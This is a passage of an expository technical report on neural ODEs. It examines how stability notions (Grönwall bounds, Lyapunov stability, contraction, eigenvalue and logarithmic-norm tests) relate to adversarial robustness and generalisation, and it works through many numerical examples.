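# Stability to input perturbations in neural ODEs, and whether it leads to generalisation

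## What is a neural ODE, and what do stability, robustness and generalisation mean for it?

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a machine-learning model that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The input, or a list of its features, is the initial state. A neural network computes the state's rate of change at every moment, and the state at a fixed end time T is the output. Researchers have used neural ODEs to classify images, model irregular time series and generate new data.

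Because the input to a neural ODE is an initial condition, stability theory applies to it. This theory, which goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's work in the 1890s, deals with how far the solution of a differential equation moves when its starting point moves a little. Since 2017, a number of researchers have argued that neural networks need this kind of stability. They reason that if the learned equation does not amplify small changes, then small malicious changes to an image should not fool the model, and the model should also do better on images it has never seen. These benefits are separate, and neither follows from stability by definition.

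### From residual layers to a differential equation

A conventional deep network passes its input through a stack of layers. In a residual network, or ResNet, each layer adds a correction to the features it receives instead of replacing them:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + h f(xₖ, θₖ)

Here xₖ is the vector of features after k layers, f is a small neural network, θₖ holds the weights of one layer, and h is a step size. Ordinary ResNets have h = 1. Haber and Ruthotto (2019), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, a paper that first appeared in 2017, wrote h explicitly, because the formula then matches the Euler method, the simplest recipe for solving a differential equation numerically. The recipe is to take the current rate of change, pretend that it stays constant for a time h, move accordingly, and repeat. The equation that these steps approximate is

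dx/dt = f(x, t, θ), with x(0) equal to the input.

How well Euler steps approximate an ODE's solution depends on the step size h. For dx/dt = x with x(0) = 1, the exact value at time 1 is about 2.72. Ten Euler steps of 0.1 give 2.59, and a single step of 1 gives 2. So a ResNet with few layers and h = 1 can behave rather differently from the corresponding ODE.

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, took the limit of ever more layers and ever smaller steps, and defined the model by the differential equation itself. A standard numerical solver chooses the steps to keep its estimated error within a tolerance. The model has no obvious depth, and the closest equivalent is the number of times the solver evaluates f, which rose during training in their experiments. On MNIST, an easy task of classifying small images of handwritten digits, they replaced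 the six residual blocks of a ResNet with one ODE block. The test error was almost unchanged, at 0.42% against 0.41% for the ResNet, with 0.22 million parameters instead of 0.60 million.

The weights may change over time or stay fixed. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) uses weights that are constant on each of several successive intervals. If the intervals and the Euler steps both have length 1, Euler's method gives exactly the ResNet. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) mostly studies the simplest case, dx/dt = σ(Ax + b), where the weight matrix A and vector b stay constant over the whole time interval and σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each coordinate.

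The flow map is the function that takes the state at time 0 to the state at time T. Under mild conditions on f, two trajectories with different starting points never meet, so the flow map is invertible. Invertibility puts no useful limit on how far apart trajectories drift. For example, trajectories of dx/dt = 10x never cross, but the distance between any two of them grows about 22,000-fold by time 1.

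### The classifier around the equation

A flow map has as many outputs as inputs, but an image classifier may have to turn thousands of pixel values into ten scores. In *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Yan, Du and colleagues (2019) therefore put the ODE in the middle of a three-part model, which has become the usual design. A feature extractor reduces the image to a smaller set of features, the ODE block transforms those features, and a linear classifier computes the scores from them.

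In the MNIST model of De Marinis and colleagues, an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) takes the 784 pixel values to 64 features. These features then evolve from t = 0 to t = 1. A last layer produces ten scores, which the softmax function converts to probabilities. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, three convolutional layers replace the affine map.

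A theorem about the differential equation covers only the ODE block, which sits between the model's first and last layers. If the first layer can stretch distances 20-fold and the ODE block halves them, a perturbation may still be amplified tenfold by the time it reaches the last layer. De Marinis and colleagues therefore bound the sensitivity of the whole model by the product of the factors for its parts. They then hold the first factor at its trained value, set the last to 1 and adjust the ODE block. Other authors often prove something about the ODE block but test the whole classifier, so the proof supports the test results less than it appears to.

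### Sensitivity

The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its partial derivatives. Multiplying it by a very small change in the input gives the resulting change in the output. Two Jacobians matter for a neural ODE. The Jacobian of f describes how the velocity varies with the state at one moment, and we can compute it from the weights and the current state. The Jacobian of the flow map describes how the end state varies with the starting point, and computing it requires following the whole trajectory. In one dimension, with dx/dt = ax, the Jacobian of f is a and the Jacobian of the flow map is e^(aT). For T = 1, differences between starting points grow by a factor of about 7.4 if a = 2 and shrink to about 0.14 of their size if a = −2.

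A Jacobian measures a function's sensitivity at one input. The Lipschitz constant measures the worst case over all inputs, as the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between any two of them. A model has input-perturbation stability if a small change in its input causes only a small change in its output. In this report, "stability" without a qualifier means this property. Some formal definitions of it concern a finite time T, and others concern the behaviour as time goes to infinity.

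### Robustness

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs with small, worst-case changes that make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. They explain that small changes are enough because their effects add up across many pixels. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, and an attacker shifts each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε times n times the average size of a weight. For a 784-pixel MNIST image and ε = 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, this has the same effect as changing one pixel with a weight of average size by about 78 times its full range.

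Random noise has no such effect, because its contributions mostly cancel, so a network's tolerance of noise is poor evidence that it resists attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise of the same size as their attack, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial images, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise. Training on adversarial images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

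Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker can change each one by up to a stated distance. How that distance is measured matters, because most of the theory uses Euclidean length, and a limit of 0.1 on each pixel of an MNIST image allows a change of Euclidean length up to 2.8. In the experiments of De Marinis and colleagues, the neural ODE architecture alone was not enough to make a model robust. With ordinary training, a neural ODE classified 97.7% of clean MNIST images correctly, but only 49.5% under an attack that moved each pixel by 0.06, and 6.2% when the attack moved each pixel by 0.12.

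Published percentages are not always comparable either. Yan and colleagues score a model only on images that it classified correctly before the attack. Their neural ODE still classified 27.2% of these images correctly under one attack on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Its accuracy before the attack was around 80%, so this is roughly 22% of all test images.

Five terms recur in such tests:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) with respect to the input once, and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
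- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and brings the image back within the allowed distance after each.
- AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.
- A transfer attack builds the perturbation against one model and tries it on another.
- A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance changes the model's answer on a given input.

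An attack can only establish an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack may succeed where it failed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) noted that an iterated form of FGSM, a close relative of PGD, gave better results than the single step, and described FGSM as a method for speed, not for finding the smallest harmful change. A certificate establishes a lower limit. If the ten scores together have Lipschitz constant L, and the highest score leads the next by m, then no perturbation of Euclidean length below m/(√2 L) can change the answer, because the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 L times the perturbation's length.

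### Generalisation, and the other kind of stability

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's expected loss on new data from the training distribution and its average loss on the training data. A model can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. For example, a model that misclassifies 40% of its training images and 41% of new ones has a gap of one percentage point. Accuracy under distribution shift is accuracy on data from a different source than the training data, such as photographs from another camera, or noisy images when the model was trained on clean ones. Theorems about the gap usually assume that the source stays the same, so they do not cover accuracy under distribution shift.

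Learning theorists have their own notion of stability, and they do connect it to the gap. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, consider a learning algorithm, meaning the whole procedure that takes m training examples and returns a model. The algorithm has uniform stability β if removing any one example, from any training set, changes the loss of the resulting model at any point by at most β. For losses between 0 and M they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

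expected loss ≤ training loss + 2β + (4mβ + M) √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

With 10,000 examples, M = 1, δ = 0.05 and β = 1/10,000, the terms after the training loss add up to about 0.06. With β = 0.01 they add up to about 4.9, which makes the bound useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. To be useful, the bound needs β to shrink about as fast as 1/m. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the expected gap between training and test loss equals the algorithm's average sensitivity to replacing a single example.

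In algorithmic stability, the perturbation is a change to the training set. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (2026) defines the property as insensitivity to perturbations of "the input data", meaning the data that the algorithm learns from. This can be confusing because, in the literature on neural ODEs, the input is the single image that a trained model has to classify.

Neither algorithmic stability nor stability to input perturbations implies the other. An algorithm could ignore its training data and always return the model dx/dt = 10x with T = 1. Removing a training example would change nothing, so the algorithm has perfect algorithmic stability (β = 0) and an expected generalisation gap of zero. But its model has hardly any stability to input perturbations, since a change of 0.001 in the input moves the output by 22. Conversely, an algorithm could return a model that predicts 1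 for every input if the number of training examples with label 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. This model is constant, with Lipschitz constant zero, but removing one training example can reverse every prediction.

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, add a third property, which is closer to the neural ODE literature. They call a model robust if its loss on a test sample is similar to its loss on a nearby training sample, and they contrast this with algorithmic stability. This robustness concerns the loss near the training data, whereas robust accuracy counts correct answers near the test data.

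### The claim in three links

The case for stable neural ODEs is a chain of inferences:

1. A condition on the dynamics f, which a designer can check or impose, limits how much the model amplifies a change in its input.
2. Limited amplification makes the model robust to attack.
3. Robustness, or limited amplification by itself, makes the model generalise.

The inference from dynamics to amplification is mostly a matter of proof, at least for the equation taken alone.

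Robustness depends on amplification relative to the distance between classes, or margin, and a condition on f controls only the amplification. Dividing all the weights and biases of the last layer by 1,000 reduces the Lipschitz constant of the scores by that factor, but it reduces the margins equally. The ranking of the classes stays the same for every image, so every adversarial example still works. Conversely, dx/dt = 10x amplifies perturbations enormously but never changes the sign of x, so a classifier that uses only the sign loses no robustness.

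The most ambitious claim is that stability leads to generalisation, which can mean a small gap between training and test error, high accuracy on new data or accuracy under distribution shift. A model that labels every digit image "seven" has no sensitivity to its input and a gap close to zero, but it classifies only about one digit in ten correctly. Haber and Ruthotto made the more limited claim that stable forward propagation is necessary but not sufficient for a network to generalise well.

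## When is a solution stable with respect to its starting point?

Mathematicians have several definitions of stability, and papers on neural ODEs use most of them, sometimes under the same name. Some compare a trajectory with a resting point, and others compare any two trajectories. In the formulas below, φₜ(x) is the state at time t of the trajectory that starts at x, so the flow map is φ_T, and |x − y| is the distance between two states.

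One equation serves as the example throughout:

dx/dt = x − x³

The velocity is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so a trajectory that starts at one of these equilibria stays there. Between 0 and 1 the velocity is positive, and above 1 it is negative, so every trajectory with a positive starting point tends to 1. By symmetry, every trajectory with a negative starting point tends to −1. The equation therefore sorts numbers by sign, like a classifier with two classes. Its exact solution is x(t) = x₀eᵗ / √(1 + x₀²(e²ᵗ − 1)), which makes claims about it easy to check.

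### Continuous dependence

The weakest property is continuous dependence on the starting point:

Let φₜ(x) be the state at time t of the solution that starts at x. Solutions are stable with respect to their starting points over finite times if, for every starting point x, every end time T > 0 and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that any solution starting less than δ from x stays less than ε from φₜ(x) for all t in [0, T]. The distance δ can depend on x, T and ε.

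For any end time and any tolerance, all solutions that start close enough to x stay within the tolerance of the solution from x until the end time. How close they must start may depend on the end time.

This property holds whenever f is Lipschitz, meaning that its Lipschitz constant L is finite. Grönwall's inequality, which dates from 1919, then gives

|φ_T(x) − φ_T(y)| ≤ e^(LT) |x − y|.

Howard (1998) proves this in *The Gronwall Inequality*. The gap between two trajectories grows no faster than the difference between their velocities, which is at most L times the gap. The gap therefore grows by at most a factor of e^(LT) in time T, so δ = εe^(−LT) is always small enough. Without the Lipschitz condition, a starting point may not determine a unique trajectory. For example, dx/dt = √|x|, from an exercise in Brendle's *Ordinary Differential Equations*, has infinitely many solutions that start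 at 0.

As Luo, Zou and colleagues (2024) point out in *FxTS-Net*, networks with the usual activation functions (tanh, ReLU, sigmoid) are generally Lipschitz. Practically every neural ODE therefore has continuous dependence, so we can't use this property to distinguish good models from bad ones. Haber and Ruthotto ask that forward propagation be well-posed, meaning that the output is continuous with respect to the input. Even dx/dt = 10x meets this requirement as stated, so it is more useful to know how much a perturbation can grow.

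Grönwall's factor is often far too large. In the example, trajectories that start between −1 and 1 stay there, and the slope of x − x³ on this interval lies between −2 and 1. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest absolute value of the slope, which is 2, so for T = 5 the bound is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The true worst case is e⁵, or about 148, for inputs very close to 0. The bound is loose because L doesn't depend on the sign of the slope. Its value comes from the equilibria at ±1, where the slope is negative and neighbouring trajectories approach each other fastest. Tests based on eigenvalues or the logarithmic norm take the sign into account.

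Some models need Howard's general version of the inequality. Luo and colleagues, for example, feed the extracted features into f at every moment, so a perturbed input changes the equation itself. If the perturbation changes the velocity by at most η, it adds at most η(e^(LT) − 1)/L to the final gap, or about 3.2η for L = 2 and T = 1.

### Stability of an equilibrium

The next three definitions concern an equilibrium x\*, a state at which f is zero. It is Lyapunov stable if

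∀ ε > 0, ∃ δ > 0: |x − x\*| < δ ⇒ |φₜ(x) − x\*| < ε for all t ≥ 0.

This means that trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium stay close to it forever. A single δ must work for all times. Grönwall's inequality does not supply one, because the δ it gives, εe^(−LT), shrinks to zero as T grows. In the example, the equilibrium at 0 is not Lyapunov stable. For ε = 0.5, no δ is small enough, because every trajectory that starts away from 0 eventually gets more than 0.5 away from it. A trajectory that starts at 0.01 reaches that distance at about time 4.1.

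An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and, in addition,

∃ r > 0: |x − x\*| < r ⇒ φₜ(x) → x\* as t → ∞.

So trajectories that start near the equilibrium stay near it and also converge to it. Brendle notes that convergence alone does not imply Lyapunov stability. For example, let an angle θ on a circle follow dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ. Every trajectory converges to the angle 0, but one that starts just past 0 first travels almost all the way round the circle.

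The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of all starting points whose trajectories converge to it. In the example, the region of attraction of +1 is all positive numbers, and that of −1 is all negative numbers. The unstable equilibrium at 0 is the border between the two regions.

Exponential stability adds a minimum speed:

An equilibrium x\*, which is a constant solution of the ODE, is exponentially stable if solutions that start close enough to it converge to it exponentially fast. This means there are positive constants r, M and α such that every starting point x with |x − x\*| < r satisfies |φₜ(x) − x\*| ≤ Me^(−αt) |x − x\*| for all t ≥ 0, where φₜ(x) is the state at time t of the solution that starts at x.

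In words, the distance to the equilibrium stays below an exponentially shrinking multiple of its initial value. The equation dx/dt = −x³ has an asymptotically stable equilibrium at 0 that does not satisfy this bound. A trajectory that starts at 1 is still at about 0.1 at time 50. If the constant M exceeds 1, the distance may grow before it shrinks.

### Lyapunov's direct method

Few nonlinear equations have an exact solution, so it helps to be able to prove stability without one. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) introduces Lyapunov's method, a way to do this, with a damped pendulum. We don't need a formula for the pendulum's motion to see that it comes to rest, because friction drains its energy, which is lowest when the pendulum hangs straight down.

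Lyapunov's direct method replaces energy with any smooth function V that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere in some region around it. By the chain rule, the rate of change of V along a trajectory is the dot product of V's gradient and f(x), so it can be computed from the current state alone. If this rate is never positive in the region, the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable. If it is negative everywhere in the region except at the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. If it is at most −αV for some α > 0, then V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt). When V is a squared distance, as below, this bound proves exponential stability.

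For the equilibrium at +1 in the example, take V = (x − 1)². Since x − x³ = −x(x − 1)(x + 1),

dV/dt = 2(x − 1)(x − x³) = −2x(x + 1)(x − 1)² = −2x(x + 1)V.

For x > 0 this is negative except at x = 1, so +1 is asymptotically stable. For x ≥ 0.5 the factor 2x(x + 1) is at least 1.5, so V falls at least as fast as e^(−1.5t), and +1 is also exponentially stable. The same argument with V = (x + 1)² for x < 0 shows that −1 is asymptotically stable.

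The same function gives part of the region of attraction. A trajectory cannot leave a set V ≤ ρ if V decreases everywhere in it except at the equilibrium. For every ρ below 1, this set is an interval around 1 that contains only positive numbers, so all starting points between 0 and 2 converge to 1. Starting points from 2 upwards also converge, since they move down into this interval, but the sets V ≤ ρ do not show this. Tedrake works through the same equation with time reversed, dx/dt = −x + x³, which makes 0 stable and 1 unstable. In that case 0 attracts everything between −1 and 1, and V = x²/2 recovers exactly that interval.

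Close to the border, the proof doesn't guarantee a useful rate of convergence. At x = 0.01, the factor 2x(x + 1) is only about 0.02, so V decreases, as the theorem requires, but very slowly.

### Contraction

Contraction compares trajectories with each other instead of with an equilibrium:

∃ c > 0, ∀ x, y, ∀ t ≥ 0: |φₜ(x) − φₜ(y)| ≤ e^(−ct) |x − y|.

The distance between any two trajectories shrinks at least at the rate c from the start. *Walking the Score Manifold* (2026) credits this kind of analysis to Lohmiller and Slotine (1998). Contraction is the strongest property considered here because, if f does not depend on time, contraction on the whole space implies that there is exactly one equilibrium and that every trajectory converges to it exponentially, with M = 1.

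The example is not contracting, because its three equilibria stay the same distance apart. For the same reason, no classifier that gives each class its own equilibrium can be contracting everywhere, though it can be contracting in parts of the space. In the example, the slope of x − x³ is at most −0.92 where x ≥ 0.8, so any two trajectories that start there approach each other at least as fast as e^(−0.92t).

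A weaker version requires only that the distance between two solutions never grows. Its consequences depend on how distance is measured. A rotation meets the condition in the Euclidean norm, but its trajectories circle forever without converging. *Incremental stability in p = 1 and p = ∞* (2026) studies the condition with distance measured by the sum of the absolute coordinate differences or by the largest one. Under either measure, every bounded trajectory converges, and any locally asymptotically stable equilibrium is also globally asymptotically stable. The largest coordinate difference is also the distance that attacks such as FGSM and PGD usually limit.

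### Stable equilibria do not prevent amplification

The inputs 0.01 and −0.01 start 0.02 apart, each in the region of attraction of an exponentially stable equilibrium. By time 5 they have reached about 0.83 and −0.83, so the gap has grown about 83-fold. The table gives the factor by which the gap changes for three pairs of starting points.

| Starting points | Time 1 | Time 3 | Time 5 | Time 10 |
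|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 and 0.01 | 2.7 | 19.7 | 83 | 100 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 2.7 | 17.6 | 11.8 | 0.0008 |
| 0.9 and 1 | 0.16 | 0.003 | 0.00005 | below 0.00000001 |

The pair 0.01 and 0.02 may be more surprising. Both points converge to +1, so their gap eventually vanishes, but around time 4 it is about 26 times its original size. Two inputs in the same region of attraction are guaranteed to end up together, but the gap between them can grow first.

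Some of this growth near the border is unavoidable if the model is to give clearly different outputs for different classes. It becomes a problem if many real inputs lie near 0, and no stability property of the equilibria at ±1 rules that out.

### Networks stop at time T

Lyapunov, asymptotic and exponential stability all concern behaviour over infinite time, but a neural ODE produces its output at a fixed time T. Yan and colleagues set T = 1 in practice, as do Luo and colleagues.

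Stability over infinite time may be a poor guide to how much perturbations have grown by time 1, as two small examples show. Suppose a state follows dx/dt = 10x until time 1 and dx/dt = −x afterwards. The equilibrium at 0 is exponentially stable, with α = 1 and M = e¹¹, yet a network that stops at time 1 produces its output when perturbations are largest, at about 22,000 times their initial size. Conversely, dx/dt = 0.01x has an unstable equilibrium, but by time 1 it has amplified perturbations by only 1%.

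Over a finite time, every Lipschitz equation has a finite amplification factor, so stability depends on how large that factor is. De Marinis and colleagues define stability by the constant C in |φ_T(x) − φ_T(y)| ≤ C|x − y|. They call a neural ODE contractive if C < 1, stable if C is moderate and unstable if C is much larger than 1. "Moderate" has no fixed meaning here and probably cannot have one, because how much amplification is tolerable depends on the margin between classes. Contraction at rate c > 0 is the one strong property that carries over to any end time T without further conditions, because it guarantees a factor of at most e^(−cT).

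Methods that rely on equilibria need a late enough end time T. In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) introduce SODEF, a model designed to place the features of each image near a stable equilibrium. They argue that a small perturbation will then hardly affect the output "for large enough T". In the example, a small positive input x₀ takes a time of about 1.9 + ln(1/x₀) to come within 0.01 of the equilibrium at +1, which is 6.6 for an input of 0.01 and 15.8 for an input of one millionth. No single T is large enough for the whole region of attraction, so the argument holds only for inputs that start well inside it.

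The value of T is partly a convention. Running dx/dt = 10(x − x³) until time 1 gives the same output as running dx/dt = x − x³ until time 10. Larger weights can therefore compensate for a small T, but they also make solutions near 0 diverge faster.

Luo and colleagues address the time limit directly. They observe that most earlier methods aim at exponential convergence, and they ask instead for fixed-time stability, which means that all trajectories reach the equilibrium by a time T_max that does not depend on where they start. A sufficient condition is

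dV/dt ≤ −α₁V^(1+1/μ) − α₂V^(1−1/μ), with α₁, α₂ > 0 and μ > 1,

which guarantees arrival by time μπ/(2√(α₁α₂)). The first term makes V fall quickly when it is large, and the second keeps it falling fast enough near zero to get there in finite time. With μ = 2 and α₁ = α₂ = π, every trajectory arrives by time 1.

Trajectories of a Lipschitz equation never meet, so none can reach an equilibrium in finite time, because it would meet the trajectory that stays there. Luo and colleagues assume that their networks are Lipschitz, so these networks can satisfy the condition only down to some small distance from the equilibrium, not in a whole neighbourhood of it. This may be good enough for a classifier, but it is weaker than the definition.

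### Do non-crossing trajectories make a network robust?

Researchers have also used the fact that trajectories never meet to explain why neural ODEs might be robust without special training. Yan and colleagues illustrate the argument in one dimension. Because trajectories cannot cross, the trajectory of an input that starts between two neighbours stays between theirs. A slightly perturbed input therefore ends up between the neighbours' outputs. Yan and colleagues contend that a convolutional network has no such bound on the change in its output, and conclude that neural ODEs are "intrinsically robust". *Robust Prototypical Few-Shot Organ Segmentation with Regularized Neural-ODEs* (2022) repeats the argument, and De Marinis and colleagues report it without objection in their review of earlier work.

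Even in one dimension, where a trajectory always stays between the two that start on either side of it, it may not be stable, because nothing limits how far apart those two end up. For example, if dx/dt = 10x, the trajectory that starts at 0 stays there, but those that start at −0.01 and 0.01 are about 10²⁰ apart by time 5.

In two or more dimensions, a trajectory can go around its neighbours, so they no longer confine it. The flow map is still a homeomorphism, meaning a continuous map with a continuous inverse, a result that Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019) use in *Augmented Neural ODEs*. If a small sphere of starting points surrounds an input, the image of the sphere at time T therefore surrounds the output for that input, but the flow may stretch that image into a long, thin shape.

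Dupont and colleagues regard non-crossing as a limitation, and their experiments suggest that it can encourage stretching. They trained neural ODEs to separate a disc from a ring around it. No flow can do this exactly, because the disc would have to pass through the ring. The trained model pushed the disc through the gaps between the ring's training points. This distorted the space heavily, and the solver needed many more steps to compute the flow.

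Paths can cross without amplifying the differences between inputs. A single residual layer with f(x) = −2x and h = 1 maps x to −x, which preserves every distance. It also swaps 1 and −1, which Dupont and colleagues prove no one-dimensional flow can do.

Conventional networks have a bound too. If f has Lipschitz constant L, one residual layer with step size h stretches distances by at most 1 + hL, and N layers by at most (1 + hL)^N. With T = Nh, this never exceeds Grönwall's factor e^(LT). For L = 2 and ten layers with h = 0.1, the bounds are 6.2 for the residual network and 7.4 for the differential equation. Yan and colleagues solved their equations with Euler steps of 0.1, so the models they tested were residual networks of this kind, for which non-crossing is not guaranteed. Those models withstood attacks better than the convolutional networks in the comparison, but non-crossing cannot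 explain the difference.

Yan and colleagues nearly concede the point when they turn to improving their model. They write that the key is to control the difference between neighbouring trajectories, citing Grönwall's inequality. Because they find the Lipschitz constant of f very difficult to bound directly, they make f independent of time and add a training penalty on movement of the state after time T.

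Kang and colleagues reply that neither non-crossing nor this penalty guarantees robustness. Their counterexample is the equation dx/dt = 0, which acts as the identity map. Its trajectories never cross, f does not depend on time and the state never moves. It therefore meets every condition perfectly, but any perturbation to the input appears unchanged in the output.

They say that "Lyapunov-stable" equilibria are missing, but they use this term only for equilibria where all eigenvalues of the Jacobian of f have negative real parts, which makes the equilibria asymptotically stable. In the usual terminology, every point is a Lyapunov-stable equilibrium of dx/dt = 0, with δ = ε. The solution map of this ODE is the identity, which is also stable to input perturbations because its amplification factor is exactly 1. However, the identity cannot remove a perturbation, so a classifier with such an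 ODE block is exactly as robust as the same classifier without it.

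## Which tests on the Jacobian show that perturbations will not grow?

Researchers examine the Jacobian of f to find out how much a neural ODE amplifies changes to its input, because running the model on altered copies of each input would not cover every possible change, however many we used. Below, J(x) is the Jacobian of f at the state x.

### The variational equation

Suppose that x(t) is the trajectory of an input and x(t) + y(t) is the trajectory of a slightly altered copy. Subtracting one differential equation from the other gives

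dy/dt = f(x + y) − f(x) ≈ J(x(t)) y.

The approximation improves as y shrinks, and an infinitesimal perturbation follows the linear equation exactly. To track every direction at once, we replace the vector y by a matrix Y that starts as the identity:

dY/dt = J(x(t)) Y, with Y(0) = I.

This is the variational equation. Its solution Y(T) is the Jacobian of the flow map at the input, so a small initial perturbation v becomes Y(T)v by time T. The largest singular value of Y(T), written ‖Y(T)‖, is the largest factor by which it can scale a perturbation.

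In one dimension, the growth factor Y(T) is the exponential of the integral of J along the trajectory. For dx/dt = x − x³, J = 1 − 3x², which is positive while x is between −0.577 and 0.577. If the input is 0.01, a tiny perturbation to it grows until about time 4.3, when x passes 0.577 and the growth factor is 38. By time 5 the factor has fallen to 26.

This formula fails in general in higher dimensions, because the order of matrix multiplications matters. For example, stretching a vector and then rotating it can give a different result from rotating it first. A test applied to J separately at each moment does not account for this order, so it can give the wrong answer.

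### Three tests on one matrix

Papers on neural ODEs use three tests:

- The eigenvalue test requires all eigenvalues of J to have negative real parts (or, in some versions, real parts of at most zero).
- The logarithmic norm μ₂(J) is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of J, (J + Jᵀ)/2. It is the fastest rate at which J can make any perturbation grow at that moment. If it is never positive, no perturbation grows.
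- The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is λ = (1/T) ln ‖Y(T)‖, the average exponential growth rate, up to time T, of the most amplified infinitesimal perturbation.

They can disagree badly even for a linear equation dx/dt = Ax, where J is the constant matrix A. Take

A = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]],

where each inner bracket is a row. Both eigenvalues are −1. The solution that starts at (a, b) is e^(−t)(a + 10tb, b), so the perturbation (0, 1) becomes (3.68, 0.37) by time 1, and its length has grown 3.7-fold. The symmetric part of A is [[−1, 5], [5, −1]], so the logarithmic norm is 4, which allows growth by a factor of e⁴, or 54.6.

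| Time | True worst-case factor | e^(−t), from the eigenvalues | e^(4t), from the logarithmic norm | Finite-time Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 3.81 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.37 | 54.6 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.007 | 490 million | −0.22 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | −0.54 |

The eigenvalues do not reflect the temporary growth because they do not depend on the entry 10, through which the second coordinate feeds into the first. They correctly show that every perturbation eventually dies out, but this does not help if the network stops at time 1, because the worst perturbation takes until about time 3.6 to shrink below its initial size.

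The bound from the logarithmic norm is nearly exact at time 0.1 but far too large at time 10. A perturbation in the direction (1, 1) grows at rate 4 at first. It then turns towards the first axis, where perturbations shrink, but the bound uses a growth rate of 4 throughout.

The finite-time exponent gives the true growth factor by definition, which here is e^1.31 = 3.7. For a constant matrix, the exponent is close to the logarithmic norm when T is very small and approaches the largest real part of the eigenvalues as T grows. Its sign can therefore depend on T, so the exponent is hard to interpret without its time interval.

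### Eigenvalues along a trajectory

Castañeda and Robledo (2018), in *A Spectral Dichotomy Version of the Nonautonomous Markus–Yamabe Conjecture*, recall that the eigenvalue test is reliable at an equilibrium. But an input usually starts away from equilibrium, and a perturbation to it may grow before the state gets there.

For the equation dx/dt = σ(K(t)ᵀx + b(t)), Haber and Ruthotto say that forward propagation is stable if the weight matrix K changes slowly enough and no eigenvalue of the Jacobian J has a positive real part at any time. They add that a more accurate statement needs "kinematic eigenvalues", which generalise eigenvalues to equations that change over time.

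Their illustration uses three ResNets with ten identical layers, a step size of 0.1, tanh activations and two features. The only difference is the weight matrix:

- K₊ = [[2, −2], [0, 2]]
- K₋ = [[−2, 0], [2, −2]]
- K₀ = [[0, −1], [1, 0]]

They feed each network the inputs (0.1, 0.1), (−0.1, −0.1) and (0, 0.5), and plot the paths. Under K₊ the first two inputs start close together but move off in opposite directions. Under K₋ all three approach the origin, and under K₀ they rotate around it. The factors in the last column come from working through the ten layers for the first two inputs.

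| Matrix | Eigenvalues | Logarithmic norm | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| K₊ | 2, 2 | 3 | × 4.3 |
| K₋ | −2, −2 | −1 | × 0.28 |
| K₀ | i, −i | 0 | × 1.05 |

Haber and Ruthotto take the first case as a sign of a network that will not generalise well. That seems hasty, since the two inputs might belong to different classes, which a classifier has to separate. They also point out that K₋ passes the eigenvalue test, but in a deep network it would wipe out the differences between inputs and make the training gradients vanish. They therefore prefer eigenvalues with real parts close to zero, as in K₀, and build architectures around such matrices.

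Their next step is a shortcut that does not hold in general. The Jacobian is J = DKᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes, meaning the derivatives of σ at the current state. Since these slopes are never negative, Haber and Ruthotto replace the condition on J by the same condition on K, which is easier to check. A counterexample is

Kᵀ = [[1, −4], [2, −3]], with eigenvalues −1 ± 2i.

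If the slopes are 1 and 0.1, the Jacobian J is [[1, −4], [0.2, −0.3]]. Its eigenvalues are about 0.35 ± 0.61i, so J fails the test even though K passes it. A tanh network has these slopes when the inputs to its two activations are 0 and about 1.8, and some state produces exactly those inputs because Kᵀ is invertible.

### A matrix that turns

The condition that the weights change slowly is essential. Lawrence Markus and Hidehiko Yamabe showed this in 1960 with the equation dx/dt = A(t)x, where

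A(t) = [[−1 + 1.5 cos² t, 1 − 1.5 sin t cos t], [−1 − 1.5 sin t cos t, −1 + 1.5 sin² t]].

The trace of this matrix is always −0.5 and its determinant always 0.5, so its eigenvalues are −0.25 ± 0.66i at every moment. Yet Paris Descartes' *HW 9* (2018), a problem set on differential equations, asks students to verify that

e^(t/2) (cos t, −sin t)

is a solution. By time 10 it is 148 times its original length.

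At each moment, A(t) stretches vectors in the direction (cos t, −sin t) and shrinks those at right angles to it. If we froze the matrix, a perturbation would rotate out of the stretching direction and eventually decay. But the matrix turns at the same speed as a perturbation that starts in the stretching direction, so that perturbation stays in the stretching direction forever.

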